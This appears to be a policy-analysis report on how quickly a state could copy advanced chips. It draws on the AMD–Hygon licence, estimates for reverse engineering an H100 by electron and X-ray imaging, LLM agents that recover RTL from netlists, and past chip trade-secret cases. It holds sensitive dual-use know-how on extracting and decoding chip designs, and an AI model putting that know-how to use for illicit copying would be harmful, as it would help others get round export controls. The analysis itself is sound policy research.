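AMD and its partner formed two companies in February 2016, according to AMD's *10-K* for 2017, an annual report to American regulators. AMD contributed patents, and the partner provided all the financing. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Will Add AMD's China Joint Venture to Entity List*, AMD owned 51% of Haiguang Microelectronics (HMC) and 30% of a design company in Chengdu, and the partner owned the rest.

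According to a trade-press article reposted by MacSurfer, HMC held the licensed technology, arranged manufacturing and had access to drawings of the chip's metal layers, while AMD closely monitored the team working on the core. But AMD told regulators that it could not by itself direct product development or manufacturing at either company, even though it owned most of HMC.

The licence cost about $293 million, payable as the ventures reached milestones, plus a royalty on sales. AMD also provided engineering support. In March 2017 it signed a second agreement with the ventures, for development work and more intellectual property. AMD recorded $48 million that year from this agreement and other services, and subtracted it from its research and development costs. This suggests AMD's engineers did a good deal of work for the ventures.

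AMD said in a statement, printed in Tom's Hardware's *AMD Fires Back at China Chip Accusations in Strongly Worded Statement*, that it had briefed the Defense and Commerce Departments about the deal starting in 2015 and that Commerce had confirmed the technology was not restricted. The Wall Street Journal reported that Pentagon officials had wanted the government's foreign-investment committee to review the deal, and that AMD refused because it thought the committee had no authority over joint ventures.

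### What AMD handed over and what it kept

The licence covered the first generation of Zen, a design for x86 processors, which run the same programs as Intel's. AMD has not published a list of the design files it supplied, so the finished chips are the best evidence of what those files contained. Hygon's processors are physically identical to AMD's, according to 3DTested's *Dual Chinese Zen-Based CPUs Beat Ryzen 5 5600X In Multi-Threaded Workloads*, a copy of a trade-press story. If that is right, they were made from AMD's layout with few changes. It is less clear whether Hygon's own engineers received the core's RTL, which they would have needed to change the core easily.

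AMD did not transfer its later designs to the ventures. In June 2019 its chief executive, Lisa Su, confirmed that they would not get Zen 2, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Not Conducting Further Technology Transfers of x86 IP to China JV* (2019). AMD also said it had protections to stop anyone from reverse-engineering its technology to develop future generations. It did not describe them, but one obvious method would be to supply the core as a finished block without its RTL.

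AMD may also have weakened the design. TechNode's *AMD claims no wrongdoing in passing US chip tech to China* (2019) relays a Wall Street Journal report that AMD removed features, such as encryption, that would have brought the chips under export controls. In its summary of 2016, AMD told investors that it had licensed "high-performance processor and SoC technology" (an SoC, or system on a chip, combines a processor with its supporting circuits). But Fortune (2019) later reported AMD as saying that the joint venture did not involve its high-performance chips. Both descriptions could be accurate if Hygon received a slower version of a fast design.

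### From the agreement to the first chips

The dates below come from AMD's annual reports and summary of 2016, Tom's Hardware, and Feldman's *China Begins Domestic Production of AMD Server CPUs* (2018).

| Date | Step | Months after the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | AMD and its partner form the ventures and AMD licenses the design | 0 |
| By the end of 2016 | AMD delivers the first licensed technology | at most 10 |
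| March 2017 | AMD starts shipping its own Zen desktop chips | 13 |
| End of June 2017 | The first licence no longer requires AMD's continuing involvement | 16 |
| By July 2018 | Hygon is manufacturing its version, Dhyana | 29 |
| During 2018 | AMD completes the technology milestones of the second agreement | 22–34 |
| June 2019 | The United States restricts Hygon and the ventures | 40 |

The 29 months overstate how long the copying took, because AMD had not finished Zen when it signed the licence. Hygon was in production at most 16 months after AMD shipped its first Zen chips, and about a year after AMD's required involvement ended. Someone who stole the files of a finished product would start roughly where Hygon was in the spring or summer of 2017.

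Part of that last year was probably unavoidable, because Hygon still had to wait for wafers and fix any faults in the first chips. The Kiev institute took up to 28 months to produce a prototype of its copy of Intel's 8080. A Zen die has about a million times as many transistors as the 8080, but Hygon's engineers did not have to trace any of them.

Volume production is harder to date. AMD received no royalties in 2016 or 2017, so sales had not begun by then. Hygon lost money in both 2019 and 2020, which it attributed partly to low revenue from its new products. It first made a profit in 2021, on revenue of 2.3 billion yuan (about $360 million). If that profit marks the point when sales became large, Hygon took more than five years from the agreement to reach it. But Hygon had to win customers, which a state breaking out of the treaty would not need to do.

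By June 2019 Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker that partly owned Hygon, had put Dhyana processors into machines used by the Chinese military, according to the US Commerce Department. That was less than a year after Feldman reported that production had begun, and well before the chips were profitable.

### The foundry and the process

A foreign-owned foundry almost certainly made the first Dhyana wafers. Hygon has no factory of its own, 3DTested describes the chips as 14-nanometre, and SMIC did not reach 14-nanometre production until 2019. The phrase "domestic production" in Feldman's headline is therefore misleading.

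That foundry was probably GlobalFoundries. AMD's supply contract required it to buy nearly all its own processors there, and the first Zen chips used GlobalFoundries' 14-nanometre process. GlobalFoundries had licensed that process from Samsung, so Samsung could perhaps have made the chips with few changes. Other foundries are unlikely because making a physically identical chip requires an almost identical process.

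If so, Hygon avoided the refitting that a state with a stolen TSMC layout and only its own factory would face.

### How Dhyana compared with AMD's chips

According to Feldman, Dhyana reportedly differed from AMD's server chip only in the manufacturer's name and family number stored in the chip. It could therefore use AMD-compatible operating systems, compilers and program libraries. Hardware tests later found larger differences.

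Cutress and Wilson (2020), in *Testing a Chinese x86 CPU*, examined two Hygon systems for the technology site AnandTech. One had an eight-core processor with a single Zen die. The other had two 32-core server processors, each built from four dies, as in AMD's first Zen server chip.

Hygon's chips used Chinese cryptographic functions, which would help the company sell to the Chinese government and state-owned companies. They did whole-number arithmetic about as fast as AMD's chip, but AnandTech's *Hygon CPUs* found in tests of individual instructions that some operations on fractional numbers were slower. Hygon's chip could start only one simple addition of fractional numbers per clock cycle, compared with two on AMD's. Unlike AMD's chip, it also had to finish each division or square root before starting the next.

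In ordinary Windows programs, the eight-core Dhyana generally performed between AMD's six-core Ryzen 5 1600X and its eight-core 1800X. In a few tests it lost badly even to the Athlon 200GE, a cheap two-core AMD chip. Cutress and Wilson also found that AVX and AVX2, instructions that process many numbers at once, did not work properly. The eight-core system was an engineering sample, so some of its faults might not have appeared in the chips Hygon sold.

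The reviewers guessed that AMD had been told to slow down or disable certain instructions before it could export the design. This is plausible because it fits AMD's claim that the technology performed worse than other processors on the market, and because Hygon had no reason to slow its own product. Fractional arithmetic matters for scientific simulation and AI, so a similar restriction would badly hurt an accelerator's performance. A thief could get a faster design than a licensee, because stolen files would normally contain the full-speed version.

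### After the 2019 restrictions

The Commerce Department added Hygon and the joint ventures to its Entity List in June 2019, citing Sugon's military customers. AMD stopped transferring technology, but by then it had little left to deliver. AMD's *10-K* for 2018 states that it had completed every technology milestone under the second agreement. The restrictions therefore cut Hygon off from AMD's help and later designs, but Hygon still had the Zen technology it had already received.

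Before listing its shares in 2022, Hygon told investors that AMD no longer gave it technical support, that it had developed its later products itself, and that it could still use the technology it had licensed. It was already selling a second generation of processors. A third was available by the end of 2023, according to *国产 CPU+DCU龙头，AI算力国产化势不可逆* (2024), a Chinese broker's report.

*Hygon's 128-Core & 512-Thread C86 CPU Targets Intel Xeon* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that the C86-5G, which Hygon presented in June 2026, has up to 128 cores, can run 512 threads (separate streams of instructions) at once and does 15% more work per clock cycle. The chip succeeds the C86-4G, and Hygon is also developing more AI accelerators, according to *Китайские x86-процессоры Hygon C86-5G получили 128 ядер с поддержкой 512 потоков* (ServerNews, 2026).

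Hygon's existing accelerators, which it calls DCUs, went on sale in large numbers in 2021. The broker's report expected the first of them to reach at least 40% of the performance of Nvidia's A100. It is unclear how much of the DCUs' design came from AMD, which also designs GPUs but described the 2016 licence as covering processor technology. Even if Hygon designed them independently, it could have used skills and money gained from its processor business.

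Hygon has done well commercially without AMD. Its annual report, 海光信息 (2026), shows dividends of 557 million yuan for 2025, equal to 21.88% of its profit. That implies a profit of about 2.5 billion yuan, nearly eight times the 2021 figure. Revenue rose another 58% in the first nine months of 2026, though quarterly growth slowed (Li, 2026, *Hygon's revenue jumps 58% on AI chip demand*). These figures are better evidence of Chinese demand for domestic chips than of the quality of Hygon's designs, since many of its customers want to avoid American suppliers or cannot buy from them.

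Sanctions also limit which foundries Hygon can use. SMIC is the most likely maker of Hygon's newer processors because it is China's leading foundry, but this is an inference. If SMIC does make them, Hygon has had to adapt at least one design to a new process without AMD's help.

### Did Hygon learn to develop the design?

Hygon had a lot to learn about designing processors. Its 2022 reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange lists three core engineers who had left jobs at Sugon between February and September 2016. One had been deputy head of research and development, another a deputy chief engineer in the research centre, and the third a deputy chief engineer for storage products. Sugon builds computers from processors, which requires different skills from designing a processor core.

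Tom's Hardware's *China's dual 16-core Hygon CPU server rack barely outperforms a quad-core Skylake* says that all of Hygon's server chips still used AMD's 2017 Zen design. In an AI benchmark, an ordinary AMD desktop chip scored 2.5 to 4 times as high as a Hygon server with many more cores. However, Tom's Hardware could not identify the Hygon model, and a server that performs badly on one benchmark might still have a redesigned core.

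The same article reports that Hygon had adapted Zen to AMD's newer SP5 server socket. AMD's own SP5 chips use a later type of memory than the first Zen chips did. If Hygon's do too, its engineers must have done real design work to connect the old core to new memory interfaces, whether they designed those interfaces or bought them.

The C86-5G is better evidence that Hygon can now change the core itself. Its figures imply four threads per core, while AMD's Zen cores run two. To add two threads, engineers have to change how the core stores and schedules each thread's work and keeps it separate from the others, then verify all of it again. They couldn't do this by copying a finished layout. But the thread count and the 15% gain come from Hygon's own presentation, so they are stronger evidence of what Hygon set out to build than of how well the chip works.

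Hygon seems to have reproduced Zen first and learned to develop it later. It had the first chip in production within two and a half years, but did not present the four-thread core until 2026, ten years after the agreement and seven after AMD's support ended. AMD released several new generations in the meantime, but the first chip might be enough for a state in breakout.

### Limits of the benchmark

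A thief might be able to move faster than Hygon, which was a business that had to meet contractual milestones, work through two companies with different owners and add the cryptography its customers wanted. AMD was also busy launching its own Zen chips in 2017 and had little reason to put Hygon's first. A state that treated the project as an emergency could add staff, order wafers before all the checks were finished and accept chips that a paying customer would reject.

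A thief would still lack most of what made Hygon fast:

- AMD's engineers, who could explain why a circuit behaved unexpectedly
- the test programs and measurements that AMD had from making the same chip
- a willing foundry that already made the chip for its designer
- confidence that the files were complete and that nobody had tampered with them

These advantages probably outweigh the delays in most cases, and the foundry matters most. A thief with complete files for a finished chip and a factory with a nearly identical process would be an exception, and might match or even beat Hygon's final year.

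The benchmark also fits some chips better than others. Hygon's 32-core Dhyana processor has about 19 billion transistors, but it is four copies of one die, so engineers had to finish only one layout. Nvidia's A100 has nearly three times as many transistors, all on a single die. Dhyana also used ordinary memory modules that anyone could buy, so the case doesn't show how long a copier would need for an accelerator's memory and packaging.

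## Reverse engineering a purchased accelerator

A state with neither a licence nor stolen files could still buy an accelerator and take it apart. A finished chip contains its whole layout in physical form. Fyrbiak and colleagues therefore argue that reverse engineering will always succeed given enough resources, and that the question is how much time and money it takes. Nobody is known to have published a complete extraction of a modern AI accelerator, so estimates have to rest on work with smaller chips and some arithmetic. Photographing a modern accelerator looks feasible for a well-funded laboratory. Turning the photographs into a correct circuit is much harder, and even a perfect circuit would leave a lot of design work to do.

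### From package to netlist

*SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 research papers on hardware reverse engineering, gives the fullest public account of the process. It divides the route from chip to netlist into five stages: preparing samples, imaging them, joining the images, recognising what the images show, and extracting the netlist.

Technicians start by removing the package, chemically or mechanically. An accelerator's package usually holds stacks of memory beside the processor, so they also have to separate the processor from the memory. They often sacrifice one sample by cutting through it to see the number, thickness and composition of its layers. A laboratory with a database of manufacturing technologies may be able to identify the chip's manufacturing process from these measurements, according to *CRESS* (2026), a paper on how vulnerable chips are to reverse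 engineering.

The next step is delayering, in which technicians remove one layer at a time, photograph what lies beneath, and try to keep the surface flat. The finest wiring layers of an advanced chip are less than a tenth of a micrometre thick, while a large accelerator is nearly 30 millimetres across. Keeping the surface level to within one layer is like levelling a football pitch to about a third of a millimetre. If one corner wears through early, the wires there are lost and the laboratory needs another sample. Perfect results take several samples of the same chip, which a state that had bought thousands could easily spare.

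Light microscopes can't resolve modern transistors, so laboratories use scanning electron microscopes, which sweep a beam of electrons across the surface and build up a picture point by point. One picture covers only a tiny part of a layer, so the microscope photographs the layer as a grid of overlapping tiles. Software uses the overlaps to position each tile, adjusts many tiles together so that small errors don't add up across the chip, and then aligns the layers with one another. If a layer is off by the width of one wire, the vertical connections between layers, called vias, will appear to touch the wrong wires.

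Software then has to recognise the wires, vias and logic cells in the images. Because most digital logic consists of standard cells, an analyst can work out the function of each cell type once and let software find every other copy. To extract the netlist, the software follows each wire from cell to cell, including through the vias.

Mistakes at one stage carry over into the next. A speck of dust can hide a short piece of wire, and the netlist will then have a broken connection that the real chip doesn't have. Two wires that blur together in a picture become a short circuit in the netlist.

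### How often recognition fails

Researchers have tested recognition on older chips with fairly good results. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues looked for hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes that a factory might secretly make to a chip. One team made sure that each of four chips differed from its design file in ten places, by adding or replacing logic cells. A second team had to use electron-microscope images to find the differences.

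| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined | 2.1 mm² | 1.8 mm² | 1.1 mm² | 1.0 mm² |
| Changes found | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Imaging time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |

The second team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, and in each case one cell had replaced another that looked much like it. Such mistakes would be a serious problem for a copier, since reading one type of gate as another changes what the circuit does. The copier's task is also harder, because the second team had the design file and only had to check images of a single layer against it, without tracing any wires.

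Better equipment might have prevented the misses. Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, said that some electron microscopes are designed specifically for photographing chips (*Detecting manipulations in microchips*, an article from CASA, the German research cluster behind the study). A clean room would also have helped, because dust and debris caused some of the false alarms.

AI has since improved the recognition of wires. Engineers usually had to retune older software for every chip, and sometimes for every layer. *SAMSEM* (Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) adapted a general image-recognition model from Meta, using pictures of 48 metal layers from 14 chips made on 200-nanometre to 20-nanometre processes. During training, the researchers penalised the model for wrong connections as well as wrong pixels, because a broken wire does harm, unlike a slightly ragged one.

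Their error rate counts wires that the software breaks, merges, misses or adds by mistake. After training on seven of the chips, the model had an error rate of 0.72% on new pictures of the same chips and 5.53% on the seven chips left out of training. The best earlier method they could reproduce had rates of 4.44% and 22.25%. Training on all 14 chips lowered the model's rate to 0.62%.

That is a big improvement, but the error rate is still far too high for copying an accelerator. If the rate applies to each wire, a chip with a billion wires would have about six million errors.

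### Imaging an 814 mm² die

Nvidia's H100, an AI accelerator released in 2022, has 80 billion transistors on a die of 814 square millimetres. The number of pixels needed to photograph one layer is the area of the die divided by the area of one pixel:

- At 10 nanometres per pixel, one layer has 8.14 trillion pixels. A microscope that records 10 million pixels a second needs about 9.4 days.
- At 4 nanometres per pixel, one layer has about 51 trillion pixels, and the same microscope needs about 59 days.

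The coarser pixels would probably be enough for most of the upper wiring, but the transistors and the finest wires need the smaller ones. The table shows how parallel beams shorten the work for a hypothetical laboratory that photographs 16 layers, six with 4-nanometre pixels and ten with 10-nanometre pixels. The beams could come from many ordinary microscopes or from a specialised one that scans with dozens of beams at once.

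| | 1 beam | 10 beams | 100 beams |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer at 10 nm | 9.4 days | 23 hours | 2.3 hours |
| One layer at 4 nm | 59 days | 5.9 days | 14 hours |
| All 16 layers | 447 days | 45 days | 4.5 days |

These times exclude delayering, focusing, moving the sample, retaking bad pictures and the overlap between neighbouring tiles. An overlap of 10% in each direction would raise every figure by about 23%. Gehrmann and colleagues note that preparation and imaging can take weeks to months even for the chips that academics study.

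Ten million pixels a second is also optimistic by academic standards. Puschner and colleagues needed about 36 hours for roughly one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip. At that pace, one layer of an H100 would take three and a half years.

Even so, a state could solve the imaging problem by buying ten or twenty good microscopes, which would cost very little compared with a chip factory. Storage is also manageable, since the 16 layers would fill about 390 terabytes at one byte per pixel.

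Accuracy is harder to improve by spending more money. One mistake per million transistors would be excellent, thousands of times better than the published error rate for wires. But it would still leave 80,000 mistakes among an H100's 80 billion transistors, and a single wrong connection can make a processor fail.

A laboratory could find most of these mistakes by extracting the circuit from two samples and comparing the results. With 80,000 mistakes in each, the two netlists would disagree in up to 160,000 places. If an analyst needed five minutes to settle each disagreement, a team of 50 could finish in about seven weeks. At a higher error rate of one mistake per 10,000 transistors, the same team would need about 13 years. The laboratory could then settle disagreements by majority vote, using a third sample, but the vote would be less reliable because many of the mistakes would not be random.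 If the software misreads a pair of wires in one sample, it will often misread the same pair in the next.

Repetition within the chip should also help. The full H100 design has 144 copies of its main processing unit, so a laboratory can compare the copies on one die and correct each from the others. It could also photograph one copy very carefully and reuse the result, but any remaining mistake would then appear 144 times.

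### X-rays and the RAVEN programme

X-rays pass through a chip, so they can image its layers in three dimensions without removing them. The sharpest images come from ptychography, in which a beam illuminates overlapping spots on the sample and a computer reconstructs the structure from the patterns of scattered X-rays. In 2024 a team at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland used it to image part of a commercial chip from the 7-nanometre generation at a resolution of 4 nanometres, which is fine enough to study individual transistors.

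However, the sample was less than 5 micrometres across, and the researchers first had to cut it out of the chip, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. Collecting the data took 40 hours. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that an upgrade to the institute's X-ray source could in theory reduce this to one hour. An H100 has the area of more than 40 million such samples. Imaging the whole chip would take about 190,000 years at 40 hours per sample, or 4,700 years at one hour per sample.

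Laboratory X-ray machines are easier to obtain than a synchrotron, the type of large particle accelerator used in the Swiss experiment, but they produce blurrier pictures. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130-nanometre chip in just over ten hours. A new detector had made the machine 800 times faster overall than the team's previous setup. But its resolution was 75 to 80 nanometres, too coarse for the finest wires of an AI accelerator.

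X-rays are therefore more useful for studying small regions than for copying a whole chip. A laboratory could use them to examine one example of each standard cell in three dimensions, then rely on electron microscopes for the rest of the die.

Some of this work grew out of RAVEN (Rapid Analysis of Various Emerging Nanoelectronics), a programme started in 2016 by IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. Its goal was to image every layer of a one-square-centimetre area of a 10-nanometre-generation chip in under 25 days. With 16 layers and 10-nanometre pixels, this would require imaging about seven million pixels a second continuously, close to the speed assumed for the H100 above.

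RAVEN supported an earlier version of NIST's machine, as well as Swiss and American researchers who developed a way to X-ray flat chips without cutting out a tiny sample. The researchers imaged a 16-nanometre FinFET chip at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres. (A FinFET is a transistor whose gate wraps around three sides of a thin upright silicon fin.) These were advances, but no public result shows that any team met the programme's full target, though an intelligence agency might not announce a success.

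### How far ahead secret laboratories might be

Published research is well behind the chips a state would want to copy. Of the chip-extraction papers that Karadağ and colleagues plotted, 40 give the process generation studied. Most of those 40 cover generations introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four papers cover FinFET processes, which the H100 and Nvidia's older A100 both use. None cover gate-all-around transistors, the newest type, in which the gate completely surrounds the silicon.

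Published results are also hard to check. The papers came with 30 sets of code, images or other data, and the reviewers could reproduce the key results for only seven. The other attempts failed mainly because test data or scoring software was missing. Every tool the reviewers could obtain ran, so these failures don't show that the methods themselves fail, but they make it difficult to say what even the public methods can do.

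Commercial laboratories work on much newer chips. TechInsights, a Canadian company, takes chips apart for paying customers and publishes some of its findings. In 2023 it concluded that SMIC had made the main processor of a new Huawei phone on a 7-nanometre-class process. The following year it found a die made by TSMC inside one of Huawei's AI accelerators. Its reports typically contain photographs of the package and die, cross-sections, measurements of transistors and wires, and maps of the main blocks. The company also sells circuit diagrams of selected parts of chips, but no complete netlist of an AI accelerator is publicly known to be for sale.

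Chip companies routinely examine modern transistors with electron microscopes to find out why chips fail. So the lack of academic papers on reverse engineering FinFETs is probably due more to university budgets and publication restrictions than to technical limits.

Much of the capability seems to be hidden. The chip generation was not disclosed in another 39 papers on chip extraction. Public code or data accompanied only 10% of papers with defence funding or affiliations and 7% of those with industry affiliations, compared with 19% of the rest. Karadağ and colleagues add that a government agency often can't check its own contractors' results, because the tools and data are proprietary. Secret work may therefore be less reliable than its customers believe.

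An intelligence agency working in secret faces the same physical difficulties as a university. It can buy more microscopes and ruin more samples, but it still has to keep the die flat and correct the same kinds of mistakes. The best-equipped states can very likely photograph any region of a recent accelerator and extract the circuit of a selected block. They may well have extracted the entire circuits of smaller chips, particularly security chips. Extracting a complete and nearly correct netlist of an H100 would be much harder. A state could perhaps do it with a few years of preparation, but there is no public evidence that anyone has.

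### Recovering function from an unlabelled netlist

Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026) point out in *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* that a netlist is enough to clone a circuit, but a copier who wants to change the design also has to understand it. A netlist without names or module boundaries doesn't show which of its billions of gates form a 32-bit adder.

Analysts usually begin by sorting the gates into groups. Several clues help them:

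- Gates within one module tend to have more connections with each other than with the rest of the chip.
- Related gates usually lie close together on the die.
- If the same signal tells 32 storage elements when to update, those elements probably hold one 32-bit number.

Analysts then compare each group of logic gates with a library of known circuits. When a group looks like a multiplier, software can try to prove that the group gives the same output as a multiplier for every possible input.

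Control logic needs a different method. A state machine is a circuit that steps through a fixed set of states, such as "waiting", "loading" and "calculating". Its next state depends on its present one, so its wires form a loop. In *Highway to HAL*, Wallat, Albartus and colleagues (2019) released a free program that searches a netlist for such loops and works out which states each one can reach. This works well when the loops are small and separate, but in real designs feedback often joins the control logic and the data-handling circuits into one huge loop.

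In the last step, analysts have to work out what the recovered modules do together and why. Researchers have hardly studied this step, and experts still do it by hand.

AI can now do some of the earlier work. Efe and colleagues built a system called LOCA that divides a netlist into pieces and gives each piece to a separate AI agent. Each piece contains all the logic that determines the next value of a group of related storage elements. The agent rewrites the piece as short, readable RTL, and a separate program checks mathematically that the new version behaves identically to the original. If the two differ, the agent receives an example of the failure and tries again. Other agents then combine the pieces.

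The researchers tested 21 combinations of an AI model and a design. In 17 of them, LOCA recovered compact RTL that was proved equivalent to the netlist. Giving a model the whole netlist at once worked in only six. Where the netlist was divided mattered more than the size of the pieces. When the researchers used standard methods to divide two of the netlists into pieces of similar size, no attempt succeeded. LOCA's median cost with a cheap model was below one dollar per run.

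The models could have remembered public designs from their training instead of working them out. To test this, the researchers changed a public serial controller in four places. One model had recovered the original from the whole netlist in four of five attempts, but it failed all five on the altered version. LOCA recovered the altered version in all three runs, although it used a weaker model.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RTLREX*, took a similar approach to circuits without storage elements. An AI model chooses which analysis tools to run, studies the results and revises its guess. The system recovered equivalent RTL for all 30 netlists in a contest benchmark. In another test, it identified a circuit as the exponential function in bfloat16, a number format common in AI chips, from only a table of its 65,536 inputs and outputs. An accelerator contains a lot of this kind of arithmetic,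 so it might be easier to decipher than an equally large general-purpose processor.

The circuits in these tests were tiny compared with an accelerator. The largest circuit LOCA succeeded on had 4,909 gates, though an earlier version succeeded on one with 20,794. If an H100 has one gate for every four transistors, it is about a million times larger than the larger of these circuits, which cost about $25 per attempt. If costs grew only in proportion to size, an attempt on an H100 would cost about $24 million, which is well within a state's means, and the chip's repeated units would make it cheaper. But costs would probably grow faster than size, because proofs become much harder for larger designs. LOCA also handles only circuits with a single clock, while an accelerator has several.

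These limits may not last long, since AI models are improving quickly. Netlist quality is a more lasting problem, because LOCA's proof shows only that the RTL matches the netlist it was given. If the microscope missed a wire, the RTL will be missing it too. Readable RTL could still help an analyst find such mistakes, such as a counter that skips one bit, which would be very hard to notice in a list of gates.

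Designers can try to make a netlist harder to understand by rearranging the gates without changing what they do, but Efe and colleagues found that this barely slowed LOCA. A stronger defence adds gates that give correct results only with a secret key. One model often predicted the key correctly, but an attacker would need a working chip to check it, which a state that had bought accelerators would have.

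### What a perfect netlist leaves to do

Even if a laboratory produced a netlist with no mistakes, its engineers would have to lay out the whole chip again, as they would with a stolen netlist, unless their factory closely matched the original one.

The engineers would also lack the timing instructions that the original designers gave their software. Some signals in a chip may safely take two or three clock cycles to arrive, and some parts run on independent clocks. A netlist does not mark these exceptions. If the engineers apply the strictest timing to every path, the new layout may be impossible to finish or needlessly slow. If they relax the timing on the wrong path, the chip may fail only occasionally, which makes the fault very hard to trace.

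The H100's analogue parts, which include its clock generators and its fast interfaces to memory and other accelerators, would need more original work because their designs suit only one factory's process. A list of their components and connections would therefore be only a starting point. The treatment that makes some transistors faster or slower than others can also be hard to see in ordinary images. The on-chip memory blocks would need replacing too, but a factory's process design kit often includes software that generates them.

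Testing is less of a problem than it first appears. The laboratory would not have the original verification tests, but it could compare the purchased accelerator with a simulation of the new design. Simulation is slow, so this would cover only a small fraction of what the chip does. For factory testing, standard software can generate most of the test patterns for digital logic from the netlist.

Firmware might be easier still. The purchased product comes with firmware and drivers, and a faithful copy could in principle run them unchanged, much as Hygon's processor could use software written for AMD's. But the firmware may be encrypted or may depend on secret values stored in each chip. It also contains settings for the original memory interface, which engineers would have to rewrite for a new one. The state would still need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging.

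### Copying a chip and learning from it

A laboratory can learn a lot from an accelerator without copying it. A photograph of the bare die shows roughly how much area the designers gave to arithmetic, memory and communication. Marking out these blocks is easier than tracing individual cells and their connections, as *Accelerator Codesign as Non-Linear Optimization* (2017) notes. Engineers can also run test programs on a working chip, without opening its package, to measure how fast each type of memory responds and how long each instruction takes.

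Studying a chip to learn from its design requires less accuracy than copying it. If 1% of the wires in the recovered netlist of a multiplier are wrong, an expert can still recognise the multiplier and see how its designers arranged it, but a chip made from that netlist would not work. The laboratory can also study only a small region. One processing unit takes up well under 1% of an H100's area, so even a slow microscope could photograph it in days.

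The benefit to the state depends on its own designers' experience. A team that already makes accelerators might use a competitor's chip to settle a few difficult design questions, such as how to divide memory between the processing units or how wide to make the links between them. It would then write its own RTL for a factory it knows, and would understand the resulting design. A team with no design of its own would get ideas from the same study but would still have no design to manufacture.

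Chip manufacturers can also learn from a purchased chip. Cross-sections show the shape and spacing of the transistors and the materials between the wires, but not the machine settings used to produce them. A materials-analysis company like the one a former TSMC manager allegedly planned to set up in China could do much of this work.

Full copying made more sense when chips were simple. Soviet engineers could trace an Intel 8080 by hand, but an H100 has about 17 million times as many transistors. Today, a state with competent designers would probably learn from a foreign accelerator rather than copy it. Copying would appeal mainly to a state that has a suitable factory, badly needs to run existing software and has few experienced chip architects. But such a state would probably struggle to extract the netlist.

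US law makes a similar distinction. The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 protects a chip's layout for ten years, but it allows others to reproduce the layout to teach, analyse or evaluate its ideas and circuits, and to use what they learn in their own original layouts. Federal trade-secret law does not treat reverse engineering as an improper way to obtain a secret. Patents still apply, and any contract the buyer signed may also apply.

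Learning from a chip can be hard to distinguish from copying it. In 1992 an American appeals court upheld damages of about $25 million against AMD for infringing the rights of Brooktree, a smaller chip company. AMD's layout resembled a memory cell that Brooktree had repeated across much of a graphics chip. AMD argued that it had reverse-engineered the chip lawfully and pointed to records of its own long design effort, but the jury rejected this defense.

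A state that had left a chip agreement would care little about such rulings. The law matters more before breakout, because it allows companies to build laboratories, train analysts and study foreign accelerators openly. Other members of the agreement would find it hard to tell this ordinary commercial work from preparation to copy a chip.

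## How much design time could be saved

No one is publicly known to have made an AI accelerator from a stolen design, so any estimate of the time saved has to combine evidence from other chips with how long real accelerator projects take. The table compares the cases, with the legal outcome of each in brackets.

| Case | Kind of secret | Did people move too? | Did a chip follow? | Interval | Main confounder |
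|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet copy of the Intel 8080 (no court case) | design, read from bought chips | no | yes | at most 28 months from start to prototype | the chip had only 4,800 transistors |
| TSMC and SMIC (civil jury verdict against SMIC, then a settlement) | manufacturing | yes, more than 100 | yes | about a year from groundbreaking to pilot production | a licensed process and foreign machines |
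| Micron, UMC and Jinhua (UMC pleaded guilty, Jinhua acquitted) | manufacturing | yes | no volume production | 25 months from draft design rules to transfer of the process | Jinhua lost its suppliers |
| Samsung and CXMT (former Samsung employees convicted) | manufacturing, some equipment | yes | yes, DRAM | about 7 years to volume production | Qimonda's documents, state money, a first factory |
| TSMC and Tokyo Electron (five people and a subsidiary convicted) | manufacturing | yes, one engineer | no | none | the recipient makes machines, not chips |
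| Google and Zhisuan (Ding convicted of theft, acquitted of economic espionage) | chip specifications, system and software design | yes, Ding himself | no | 7 months from seeking investors to the FBI search | the company barely operated |
| Nvidia, 2022 (one gang member convicted) | RTL, according to the hackers | no | none known | unknown | nobody has confirmed a complete design |
| NXP, 2017–2020 (no court case) | chip designs sought, files unpublished | no | none known | unknown | the hackers may not have wanted to copy chips |
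| HiSilicon and Zunpai (14 people convicted) | design | yes, 12 | yes, a first chip | 7–9 months from founding to tape-out | the engineers already knew the work |
| AMD and Hygon (lawful licence) | design | AMD's engineers helped | yes | 29 months from the agreement to production | AMD's help and a matching foundry |

These intervals start and end at different points, so averaging them would be meaningless. But design secrets led to chips much sooner than manufacturing secrets did. Zunpai and Hygon could send a finished layout to an existing foundry, whereas CXMT and Jinhua had to build factories and learn to run them.

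In every recent case that produced a chip, experienced people came with the secrets. The Kiev institute had no such help with the 8080, but its engineers could trace that chip by hand. There is no modern example of a team making a complex chip from stolen files alone, so a state that hacked a design company would probably take longer than Zunpai or Hygon would have with the same files.

The failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because none is known to have involved a capable team that had a complete design and could not use it.

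### How long accelerator projects take

Google built its first TPU unusually fast. According to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017), the company designed, verified, manufactured and deployed the chip in 15 months. Its designers kept it simple. The TPU ran trained models but did not train them, plugged into existing servers as a GPU does, and lacked support for sparse matrices because adding it would have taken too long.

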